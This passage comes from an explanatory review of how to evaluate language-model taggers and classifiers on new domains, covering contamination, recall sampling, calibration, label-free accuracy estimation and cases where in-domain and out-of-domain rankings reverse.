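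Scoring can also cause part of such a gap. *PrionNER* (2026), a test on research papers about prion diseases, notes that GPT-5.4 and similar models usually return the text of a name but not its position. The tester then has to match the answer to the document before scoring it, and a slightly reworded name can count as an error.

In financial reports, a model can recognize a category and still fail to find every example of it. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, in English, French and Greek. Shown a set of marked figures and four accounting concepts, the models picked the right concept at least 97% of the time. When they were given the concept and asked for all the matching figures, they missed at least one in 27% to 42% of the sets they had identified correctly.

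Each set contained about eight matching figures, so the miss rate for single figures is much lower, roughly 4% to 7% if omissions were independent. That may be acceptable for a search tool but not for a calculation that needs every figure. Greek had the lowest recall for seven of the eight models, and models specialised in finance did little better than their general base models. Qian and colleagues tested smaller commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning switched off, so larger models may well do better.

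Results on scientific papers are broadly similar. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found that most leading models extract data well when an expert writes the prompt but can misread scientific context and nuance. Prompts the models wrote for themselves worked almost as well as the expert's.

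None of these tests includes the same task on ordinary text, so they measure how well models perform in a specialised domain but not how much their performance drops there. Iqbal and colleagues did compare the same task on news and clinical records, but they did not test the leading closed models. The size of those models' drop on specialised text is still largely unknown.

### More errors on news than on medicine

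More exposure to a domain in pretraining might not always help. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, asked GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL to summarise 50 documents from each of three domains. Two experts per domain marked every summary sentence that the source document did not support.

| | News | US legal bills | Medical papers |
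|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Share of summary sentences | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Agreement between experts on summaries (kappa) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The models made the most errors on news, probably the domain best covered in their training data. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that this familiarity is the cause, because a model trained on a lot of text about a story may add details from that text. Consistent with this, errors on news more often introduced outside information, while errors on bills and medical papers more often misrepresented the document. Some of the additions were true, but the article didn't support them.

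To estimate how familiar each domain was to the models, the researchers gave them only a document's title and asked for an overview. The overviews of news articles overlapped most with the original documents. Searching for news titles also returned more results in C4, a large collection of web text used to train the T5 models. But the high overlap may just mean that a news story is easier to guess from its headline than a study is from its title.

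There are simpler explanations for the low error rate on medical papers. Both models copied more phrases from them, and copied text rarely contains unsupported claims. The researchers also had to exclude documents too long for the models, which left about 22,000 news articles but only 200 medical papers, so the papers in the test were unusually short. Different experts judged each domain, and the doctors may have been more lenient than the linguists who checked the news. The doctors' low agreement with one another makes the medical figure particularly uncertain, though kappa, the measure of agreement, also tends to be low when errors are rare.

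The study is a counterexample to the idea that specialised text is always riskier, but it doesn't show that medical summaries are safe. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main problem for all three. Williams did not test news summaries, so it is unclear whether the difference between domains persists in newer models.

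### What can still be held out

A tester can still keep a domain's labelled examples out of fine-tuning, but pretraining may have included a great deal of unlabelled text from that domain. Developers usually don't disclose their training data, which *GLUE-X* identified as an obstacle to defining a new domain for large models. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a shift in time is the only shift anyone can be sure of.

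Training on general material from a domain, such as millions of public medical articles, gives a model an advantage that will also help in use. Exposure to the test documents is a problem because the model won't have seen future documents, and exposure to the test labels is worse because the model can repeat the answers. If a model has memorised a well-known news benchmark, its in-domain score is too high and the measured drop looks too large, whereas memorising the target benchmark makes the drop look too small.

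A tester can still hold out three things, each of which answers a different question.

| Held out | What it tests | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Text written after training ended | Performance on documents the model can't have read | The topic, the format and reused passages |
| Private documents | Performance on an organisation's own records | Similar documents that are public |
| A new label scheme | Ability to follow rules the model hasn't seen | The documents themselves |

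Text written after a model's training ended is easiest to find in public sources such as news and company reports. The tester needs the training cutoff date for the exact model version and has to switch off any web search. Even then, new documents can contain old material. The annual reports that Qian and colleagues used cover 2025, but they also repeat already published figures from the year before. New text also tends to be about new events, so a lower score could come from unfamiliar facts as well as from the lack of memorised answers.

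Private documents are closer to what a hospital or law firm needs to test a model on. A current model may well have been trained on the public clinical notes that Naik and colleagues used in 2020, but is less likely to have been trained on the private conversations. If a model scored much higher on the public notes than on a hospital's unpublished notes of the same type, memorisation would be one possible reason.

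A new label scheme is useful when the documents are public and old enough that the model may have trained on them. A hospital could define a category that no published dataset uses, label a few hundred notes, and give the model the written definition. A good score would show that the model can apply the definition to that kind of note, but not how well it handles unfamiliar notes. To test both, the hospital could apply the new labels to private documents written after the model's training ended.

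## Judging a new domain with few labels or none

An organisation that moves a tagger to a new domain usually has many documents from that domain but few or no labels. Labelling a small sample gives the most dependable estimate of how well the tagger will perform there. The model's own confidence and estimates from unlabelled text take less work, but a change of domain can distort them as well as the model's answers.

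### Sampling for precision and for recall

An annotator can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the words the tagger marked, but to estimate recall, they also have to read text the tagger left unmarked, where the missed events are. A routine check of the output covers only marked words, so it would not have revealed the news tagger's low recall on clinical notes.

The simplest way to measure recall is to pick documents at random, have an annotator mark every event without seeing the tagger's output, and count how many of those events the tagger also found. For a 95% margin of error of d, the number of true events needed is about

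n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

where r is the recall. For a recall near 56% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 380. The clinical notes that Naik and colleagues labelled contain about 106 events each, so three or four notes would seem to be enough. The same formula gives about 190 marked words for a precision of 85.7%.

This calculation assumes that events are independent, but events in the same note are not. One doctor wrote the note about one patient and probably repeated the same terms, so a tagger that misses "edema" once may miss it throughout. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labelled events per note and ρ is the correlation between results within a note. The value of ρ for these notes is unknown, so the table shows the effect of a modest value, 0.05.

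| Labelled in each note | Multiplier | Events needed | Notes needed | Words to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note (106 events) | 6.25 | 2,375 | 22 | 14,400 |
| A passage of about 60 words (10 events) | 1.45 | 551 | 55 | 3,300 |

Labeling short passages from many notes therefore takes much less work than labeling a few whole notes. The passages should start at random points, because tagging a patient's history may be very different from tagging a list of medications. The annotator can still read the rest of the note for context.

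Resampling by document gives a margin of error without a guess at ρ. The tester draws notes at random, with replacement, from the labelled ones until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculates recall on it. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recall values is the interval. This works poorly with very few notes, because three notes allow only ten different combinations. A few dozen is a more sensible minimum.

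Measuring recall takes a lot of labeling when positives are rare. In the reports of drug side effects discussed earlier, about one word in 1,500 was a person's name, so finding 380 names by random sampling would mean reading more than half a million words. The tester can read fewer words by sampling more heavily from unmarked words that scored just below the threshold, then weighting each sampled word by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample also needs some low-scoring words, because a model can wrongly give unfamiliar terms very low scores.

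### What ten examples can settle

A much smaller sample may be enough to choose between models. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ten labelled examples from a new domain could show which of two models with similar in-domain scores would do better there. Its target datasets expose models that rely on shortcuts. In PAWS, for example, a model has to recognise that "I ran from the Grand Canyon to California" is not a paraphrase of "I ran from California to the Grand Canyon". In HANS, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another that contains all the same words.

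The table shows how often each method picked the better model, averaged over many random samples of ten.

| Method | PAWS | HANS, shared run of words | HANS, shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Higher average confidence on them | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 51.4% | 49.6% |

On PAWS, the more confident model was usually the worse one. Singhal and colleagues also measured which words had influenced each model's answers. This measure beat accuracy on a few examples by one to six points, but only when they designed it around a shortcut they already knew about. They call accuracy on a few examples a surprisingly strong baseline.

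Accuracy did well partly because the models were easy to tell apart. Most were versions of one model, trained on different amounts of target data, so their target scores varied widely. Among models of different types, accuracy on ten examples identified the better one only 61% of the time. Ten examples are also far too few to estimate a score. If a model gets eight right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%.

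### Confidence in a new domain

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and average confidence estimates accuracy. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high and leaves the other cases to a person. This doesn't require calibration, because confidence only has to rank right answers above wrong ones.

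Ranking answers by confidence becomes harder when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed, as Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, including news and trivia. BERT answered 81% correctly on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, but only 45% of its other answers were. A threshold low enough to keep the good SQuAD answers therefore let through many wrong answers to other questions.

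To keep accuracy at 80%, BERT could answer only 48% of the mixed questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half its training examples came from SQuAD and half from another collection, always different from the one in the test. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% at the same accuracy, compared with 75% if it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

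The calibrator made almost no difference when all the questions came from SQuAD, or when none did. Relying on the model's own confidence is therefore less of a problem for a hospital that processes only its own notes than for a service that receives many kinds of text. If labelled examples from the target domain are available, training the question-answering model on them works better than training a calibrator.

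Some of BERT's apparent overconfidence came from the scoring. When the calibrator was trained on news questions and tested on trivia, 62 of 100 confident answers marked wrong were either valid alternatives or began or ended at a slightly different point from the expected answer.

### Company filings, news and tweets

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, ran a similar test on models that extract the names of people, organisations and places. They trained the models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings and tested them on 299 other sentences from filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets. The tweets cover general topics, so they are an extreme test and not a sample of what investors write. The researchers fitted all calibration settings on filings.

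BERT's results were as follows:

| Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 66.7 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 0.922 | 0.102 |
| News | 39.1 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 0.633 | 0.071 |
| Tweets | 35.2 | 18.4 | 24.1 | 0.615 | 0.074 |

AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct marks above wrong ones. The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting the marks into 15 bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and precision across them, giving more weight to bands with more marks.

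On filings, keeping only the more confident half of BERT's marks raised precision from 66.7% to 98.7%. On news and tweets, its confidence was not much better than chance at separating correct marks from wrong ones, although its calibration error was slightly lower than on filings. Calibration error can be low even when confidence doesn't help tell which marks are correct. For example, about 39% of the marks in the news were correct, so a tagger that gave each of them a confidence of 39% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which marks to check.

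These figures also cover only the names BERT marked. It missed four-fifths of the names in tweets, and those omissions can't be detected from its confidence in the names it did mark.

#### Five signals from a generative model

The second model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it to write a structured list of the names in each sentence and their types. Its F1 was 37.4 on filings, 22.6 on news and 26.7 on tweets.

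A written list has no single confidence score for each name, so they compared five ways of calculating one. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Signal | Calculation | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Token probability | Ordinary average of the same probabilities | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 |
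| Span probability | Geometric mean over the tokens of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Type probability | Geometric mean over the tokens of the type, such as "person" | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 |
| Self-consistency | Share of five sampled outputs with the same name and type | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

Sequence probability was best on filings but lost most of its advantage elsewhere, so a tester who compared the signals only on filings would have chosen the wrong one for tweets. The advantage probably shrank because most of the output consists of brackets, quotation marks and field names, which the model writes with near certainty in any domain. Suppose an output has 20 tokens, three of which belong to a name and have a probability of 0.5 each. If the other 17 have a probability of 1, the sequence probability is 0.90, while the span probability is 0.50.

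Self-consistency had the lowest calibration error, between 0.10 and 0.12, compared with 0.36 or more for the other signals, but it takes about six times as much computation as a single answer. In news and tweets, its precision dropped in the highest confidence band, where users would rely on it most. The model often wrongly listed a prominent capitalised word as a person or organisation in all five samples, so these errors received high confidence.

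#### What abstention gained

To test abstention, Zheng and colleagues ranked sentences by the model's lowest confidence in any name it listed. If it listed no names, they used the sequence probability. They counted a sentence as wrong if the model made any error on it, including missing a name.

| Test text | Sentences with an error | Error rate after abstention, using span probability |
|---|---|---|
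| Filings | 34.3% | Below 2% for the most confident 40% |
| News | 58.8% | About 15% to 25% when the model answers few sentences |
| Tweets | About 95% | No usefully large group with few errors |

Much of the gain on filings probably comes from sentences that contain no names. The model found about 102 of the 295 names in the filings but got about 196 of the 299 sentences entirely right. At least 94 of those 196 sentences must therefore have contained no names, so the correct output was an empty list. The most confident 40% is about 120 sentences, and many of them may also contain no names. If so, they would still save a reviewer time but would supply few names.

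Precision for individual names improved less. Keeping only the 60% of names with the highest span probability raised precision from 40.5% to 56.4% on filings, from 30.7% to 40.8% on news, and from 30.8% to 42.7% on tweets.

Abstention failed on tweets because only about 15 of the 300 had no errors, which left almost nothing to select. Counting a text as correct only if it had no errors also made tweets look worse, because they contain about two names each, compared with one per sentence in filings and news. With a recall of 24%, the model would find both names in a two-name tweet only about 6% of the time if its misses were independent. Its precision on tweets was no lower than on news.

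Zheng and colleagues recommend detecting very unfamiliar text before it reaches the tagger and sending it straight to a person, but they did not build or test a detector.

The study has other limitations. BERT had to give the exact position of each name, while the generative model only had to give the right text and type, so their scores are not directly comparable. The filings, news and tweets come from projects with different annotation rules. The calibration figures are unstable because each test set has only about 300 sentences. A larger version of Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better on news (an F1 of 52.1) than on filings (46.2). Its sequence probability also became less informative on tweets, but all the signals were about equally good there, and the researchers trained it only once. Both models are very small by current standards.

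### Confidence that a model states in words

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* finds that these numbers rank cases surprisingly well but are too coarse for setting a threshold. For example, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a collection of film review sentences, and over half its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Moving the threshold from just below 95% to just above it would send all of those cases to a person.

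If token probabilities are available, they can improve the score without extra inference. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each digit the model might have written by its probability, which gave a finer score and a better ranking.

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to its accuracy on specialised vocabulary. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) compared the confidence of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the accuracy of the equivalents they gave for technical terms. Average confidence was higher for correct answers, but the ranges overlapped so much that a wrong answer could also have high confidence.

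Agreement between repeated answers may be a more reliable measure of confidence in a new domain than token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted an agreement-based score on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on problems in others. The score's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. The method's statistical guarantee no longer applies when the language changes, so a user would still need some target labels to check the score.

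### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled text

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), a simple way to estimate accuracy without target labels. It needs a trained classifier, labelled validation examples from the source domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain.

1. Score every source validation example by the model's confidence, such as its highest probability.
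2. Find the threshold t at which the share of source examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Score the target examples. The share that falls below t is the estimated error rate on the target.

Suppose a classifier gets 830 of 1,000 source examples right. The threshold is set at 0.72 if exactly 830 of the 1,000 have a confidence above that value. If 640 of 1,000 target examples are above the threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 64%. The confidence values don't have to be calibrated. The method assumes only that the threshold that matches the number of correct predictions on the source also does so on the target.

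No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of a model's accuracy under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that complete knowledge of the source domain and the target texts does not determine accuracy on the target without a further assumption that fixes the target labels. For example, a method that uses only the text would give the same estimate for two hospitals with identical notes but different labelling rules. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related point about shifts in variables that a model can't capture from the text.

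ATC's estimates can also be wrong when the labels keep their meaning. In a simplified model with one reliable cue and one shortcut, Garg and colleagues showed that ATC remains accurate if the shortcut becomes less dependable, but overestimates accuracy if the target lacks the cases where the reliable cue is strongest. In their tests on images, the estimates were off by 4 to 10 points when the target contained familiar subgroups of each class, and by 7 to 18 points when the subgroups were new. A new medical specialty might cause a similar problem in text, though they did not test that.

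Accuracy can be the wrong thing to estimate. The news tagger labeled about 96% of all words correctly in news and 91% in clinical notes, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would have hidden the 30-point drop in recall.

#### Tests on language models

ATC did well in its first tests on text. With DistilBERT, its estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 points on online comments.

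Results on other text were less consistent. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ATC with a method that uses agreement between several fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama. The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the true score.

| Task and target text | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Reddit | 19.1% | 3.6% |
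| Question answering, Amazon reviews | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| Question answering, *New York Times* | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Question answering, new Wikipedia articles | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Inference between sentences, new genres | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Inference between sentences, image captions | 6.3% | 2.9% |

ATC was least accurate on Reddit and Amazon text. This may be partly because it was designed for classification, while these models had to choose both the start and end of an answer.

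The agreement method measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer on the source and on the target. In many cases, the relationship between source and target agreement follows the same straight line as the relationship between source and target accuracy, after a standard transformation of the percentages (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution):

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

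The tester finds a and b from agreement, which requires no labels, and then applies them to each model's source accuracy. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on the source should have about 69% on the target.

The method works only if the models make different enough mistakes. Starting each model with a different random final layer achieved this, but changing the order of the training data worked less well. With GPT-2 and OPT, the error on Reddit was 3.5% with random final layers and 9.6% with reordered data. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, which rules out many prompted systems.

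A poor straight-line fit between source and target agreement is a warning not to use the estimate, and the 2024 comparison left out image datasets where the fit was poor. Even a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which introduced the method, does not claim that the pattern always holds. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) that agreement can even rise when predictions are consistently wrong. They add a second, broadly trained model as a reference, but have tested this only on images, where the average error was 6.5 points.

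ATC did badly on prompted models. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested it on early LLaMA and OPT models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, setting the thresholds on some question-answering datasets and estimating accuracy on others. ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points, while averaging the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions gave estimates that were off by 5 to 13.

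Fu and colleagues did better by training a small model to predict accuracy from the whole distribution of confidence scores. Training it requires labelled results from many other datasets but none from the target. The best versions were off by 2.5 to 11 points, depending on the language model and type of question. On average, they were about as accurate as an estimate from 40 labelled target examples, and for many tasks labelling those examples would be less work than building the estimator. No method was reliable in every setting.

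A newer signal is how spread out a model's internal representations are. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that Llama models' representations were more spread out in groups of examples where the models had more answers right. In the published figures, the trend was clear for the 8-billion-parameter model but barely larger than the margin of error for the smallest model. The study also used labels to form the groups, so it doesn't show how to estimate accuracy in a new domain from the spread.

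### Using another model as the annotator

A stronger model can label far more text than a person, but its mistakes bias the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines corrections for this. Suppose that a judge model accepts a share h of correct answers and a share w of wrong ones. If it accepts a share s of all answers, then:

true accuracy = (s − w) / (h − w)

If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong ones and 69% of all answers, the true accuracy is 70%. People have to label a sample to measure the first two rates. As long as those rates stay the same, the estimate remains unbiased even if the tested model's accuracy on the new text differs from its accuracy on that sample. A new domain could easily change the rates, so the labelled sample should come from the target domain.

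Asking the judge repeatedly does not replace these labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a model that rated 500 items ten times each and was wrong about 70% of one class and 60% of the other. A statistical analysis of the ratings alone ranked the items backwards, with an AUC of 0.27. Adding correct labels for 50 randomly chosen items raised the AUC to 0.72. Those 50 labels alone gave almost as good an estimate of the share of positives as the labels and ratings together.

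## What a transfer result can and cannot show about reliability

A held-out domain score measures how one model performs on one collection of documents. People usually want to draw broader conclusions from it, such as that the model will work in other domains or doesn't depend on shortcuts. Some of these conclusions need far more evidence than one score.

### When a model fails

The safest conclusion is that a model that did badly on a fair sample of a domain's documents will do badly on similar documents. The news tagger, for example, will probably miss many events in other clinical notes of the same kind. This holds whatever caused the errors, as long as the test labels follow the labeling rules the user needs.

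Blaming the loss on poor transfer is a stronger claim. To support it, the tester has to rule out a harder test and different labelling rules as causes. The target drop is the usual way to check whether the test is harder.

A failure can also be specific to one setting of the model. The detector of machine-written text had too high a threshold for news, so the result shows only that it was unreliable on news at that threshold.

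### When a model passes in a few domains

A good score in one domain is much weaker evidence about other domains than about that one, even if the test includes many documents, because the sample size for a claim about new domains is the number of domains tested.

Suppose that a tester draws k domains at random from all those where the model might be used, and the model reaches the required score in every one. If a share q of all the domains would fail, the chance that all k pass is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

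q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With a single domain, the bound is 95%, so one pass provides almost no information about the other domains. The table also gives the bound when one of the tested domains fails.

| Domains tested | Upper bound if all pass | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 17 | 16% | 25% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Even these bounds are usually too optimistic, because test domains are rarely random draws. Researchers tend to use collections that already have labels, and those are often public and tidier than private records. Selection can also make the bounds too pessimistic, as when Yuan and colleagues deliberately picked difficult test domains.

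Related domains also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, as Fomin's two similar sets of harmful requests showed. In leave-one-domain-out testing, each score comes from a different model, trained on a different set of domains. If the developer then trains a final model on all the domains, no held-out domain is left to test it on.

A company with 200 client hospitals could come close to the ideal by picking 17 of them at random and labelling enough notes from each to be confident in every passing result. A hospital that only wants to know about its own notes should put the same effort into labelling those.

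### Whether the best in-domain model is best elsewhere

Developers often pick the model with the highest in-domain score and assume that it will also be the best in a new domain. Much evidence supports this assumption. When researchers test many models on the same source and target domains, the models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too. If the two accuracies are plotted against each other after the Φ⁻¹ transformation described in the previous section, the points often lie close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues reported this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", across many datasets in 2021.

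Accuracy on the line describes the order of the models, not the size of the drop, so the line would still be perfect if every model lost 20 points. The pattern is also compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that a source score poorly predicts a target score, because they compared different pairs of domains, whereas accuracy on the line compares different models on one pair.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a two-part explanation for the line: the source and target contain much the same examples in similar proportions, and a weaker model rarely gets an example right that a stronger one gets wrong. If both conditions hold, the stronger model performs better in both domains.

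The ranking of models can reverse between domains when a cue is helpful in the source and misleading in the target. Suppose that an article's content gives the right label 85% of the time in both domains, while the publisher's style gives it 95% of the time in the source and 30% in the target. A model that uses only content scores 85% in both. A model that follows style for a random half of the articles and content for the rest scores 90% in the source and 57.5% in the target, and one that always follows style scores 95% and 30%. In this example, a model loses 5.5 points in the target for each point it gains in the source.

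Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in five of six datasets, although in some the effect was small or limited to the most accurate models. Two of the five contain text. In the first, BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, classified scientific abstracts into 172 subject categories, and the out-of-domain test used abstracts from a different period. The researchers used several training methods with ten random seeds each and recorded the in-domain and out-of-domain scores after every pass through the training data. The two scores showed a clear trade-off, both within and between methods.

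The second text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. Here the second score was accuracy on the group of comments the model classified least accurately, such as non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion, so this was not strictly a held-out domain. The two scores usually peaked at different points in training when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, but training only a final layer produced almost no trade-off between them.

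Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern, in which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on a new domain, because of how they chose their models. Those studies mostly compared different architectures, all trained until their in-domain scores were high. To test this explanation, Teney and colleagues returned to their largest experiment, on images of tissue from different hospitals, and kept only the models trained for the full ten passes over the data. The inverse pattern disappeared, and the remaining models had nearly the same in-domain accuracy but very different accuracy on images from the new hospital.

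The rule that developers should make every choice using source data keeps the held-out score unbiased, but if in-domain and held-out scores conflict, it also discards the models that would have done best on the target. A developer with enough domains can avoid this and still get an unbiased score by choosing the model on one held-out domain and testing it on another. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often the scores conflict, so the in-domain score is still a reasonable first filter when nothing else is available.

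Errors in the training labels can also reverse the order. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to classify satellite images, using training data in which the region was a shortcut to the label. With clean labels, in-domain and target accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every training label, models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The relationship stayed positive, though weaker, for models that were not trained to a perfect fit.

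The likely mechanism is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of that example. Relying on such details does little harm in-domain but can cause errors when the details change. In a simpler artificial experiment with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-domain accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues used no text data, and their labels were far noisier than those reviewers found in CoNLL-2003. Their result is still a reason to be wary of fine-tuning to zero training error on a small, imperfectly labelled collection.

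### Subsets where the order reverses

A model that performs best both in-domain and on the target as a whole may still do worse than other models on part of the target. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such parts.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source and measure the in-domain accuracy of each.
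2. Run every model on every target example and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a subset size, such as 25,000 examples.
4. Search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-domain accuracy.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if their total moves away from the chosen subset size. It uses 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose the settings. The published correlations come from the remaining 20%.

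For each test, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Target | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
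| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

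The comments are the only text data, and they show the strongest reversal. The 710 models tested on them ranged from small versions of BERT to GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current prompted models. For hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produced the negative figure.

These correlations of −0.3 or −0.5 are only tendencies, so they don't establish that the best average model is the worst one on new data. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, goes further in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, telling Jarvis that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

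The size of a subset is also a poor guide to how many examples cause the reversal. Suppose a subset has 24,000 comments that every model gets right and 1,000 that better models tend to get wrong. A weak model that gets 600 of the 1,000 right scores 98.4% on the subset, and a better one that gets 400 right scores 97.6%. The correlation can be close to −1 even though the models differ on at most 4% of the comments.

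Models with higher in-domain accuracy still tend to make fewer errors on the target as a whole. The reversal matters most when the subset is a group that users care about, such as patients with a particular disease.

### Could the search create the pattern?

Anyone who searches through enough examples can find some on which better models did worse by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by measuring the final correlation on models not used in the search. A pattern caused by chance in one set of models should disappear in another. For the X-rays, they also used different types of network for the search and the test. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusion stayed the same.

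The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, and it was 0.98 in the 25,000 comments that models most often misclassified. A large subset of hard examples is therefore not enough to reverse the correlation.

None of these checks rules out wrong labels as the cause. In a task with two possible answers, a model that answers correctly 80% of the time will match a wrong label 20% of the time, and one that answers correctly 90% of the time will match it 10% of the time. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled examples, and new models will repeat the pattern. Choosing the examples that models misclassify most often doesn't test for this properly, because examples that every model gets wrong can't show a trend in either direction.

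Ordinary in-domain test sets also contain examples on which accuracy falls as models improve overall. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tracked accuracy on single images and found many such cases. Wrong or ambiguous labels explained only some of them. They also assembled a set of 1,000 images, with few label errors, on which accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as accuracy on the usual test set rose by 20. Far fewer images showed this pattern for pretrained models than for models trained from scratch.

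A search might therefore find a reversed subset even in an in-domain test set. Running OODSelect on such a set would show how much of the pattern is specific to the new domain. The published comparisons instead use random examples, the most misclassified examples, and those furthest from the training data.

A second gap is that the held-out models were tested on the same examples that the search had selected. This shows that the pattern applies to other models, but it doesn't identify a kind of document where future users should expect it. The researchers could partly describe the X-ray subset, in which one group of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the examples, compared with 61% in the full set. For the comments, their evidence of coherence is that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would. This shows that the search is stable, but not what the comments have in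 common.

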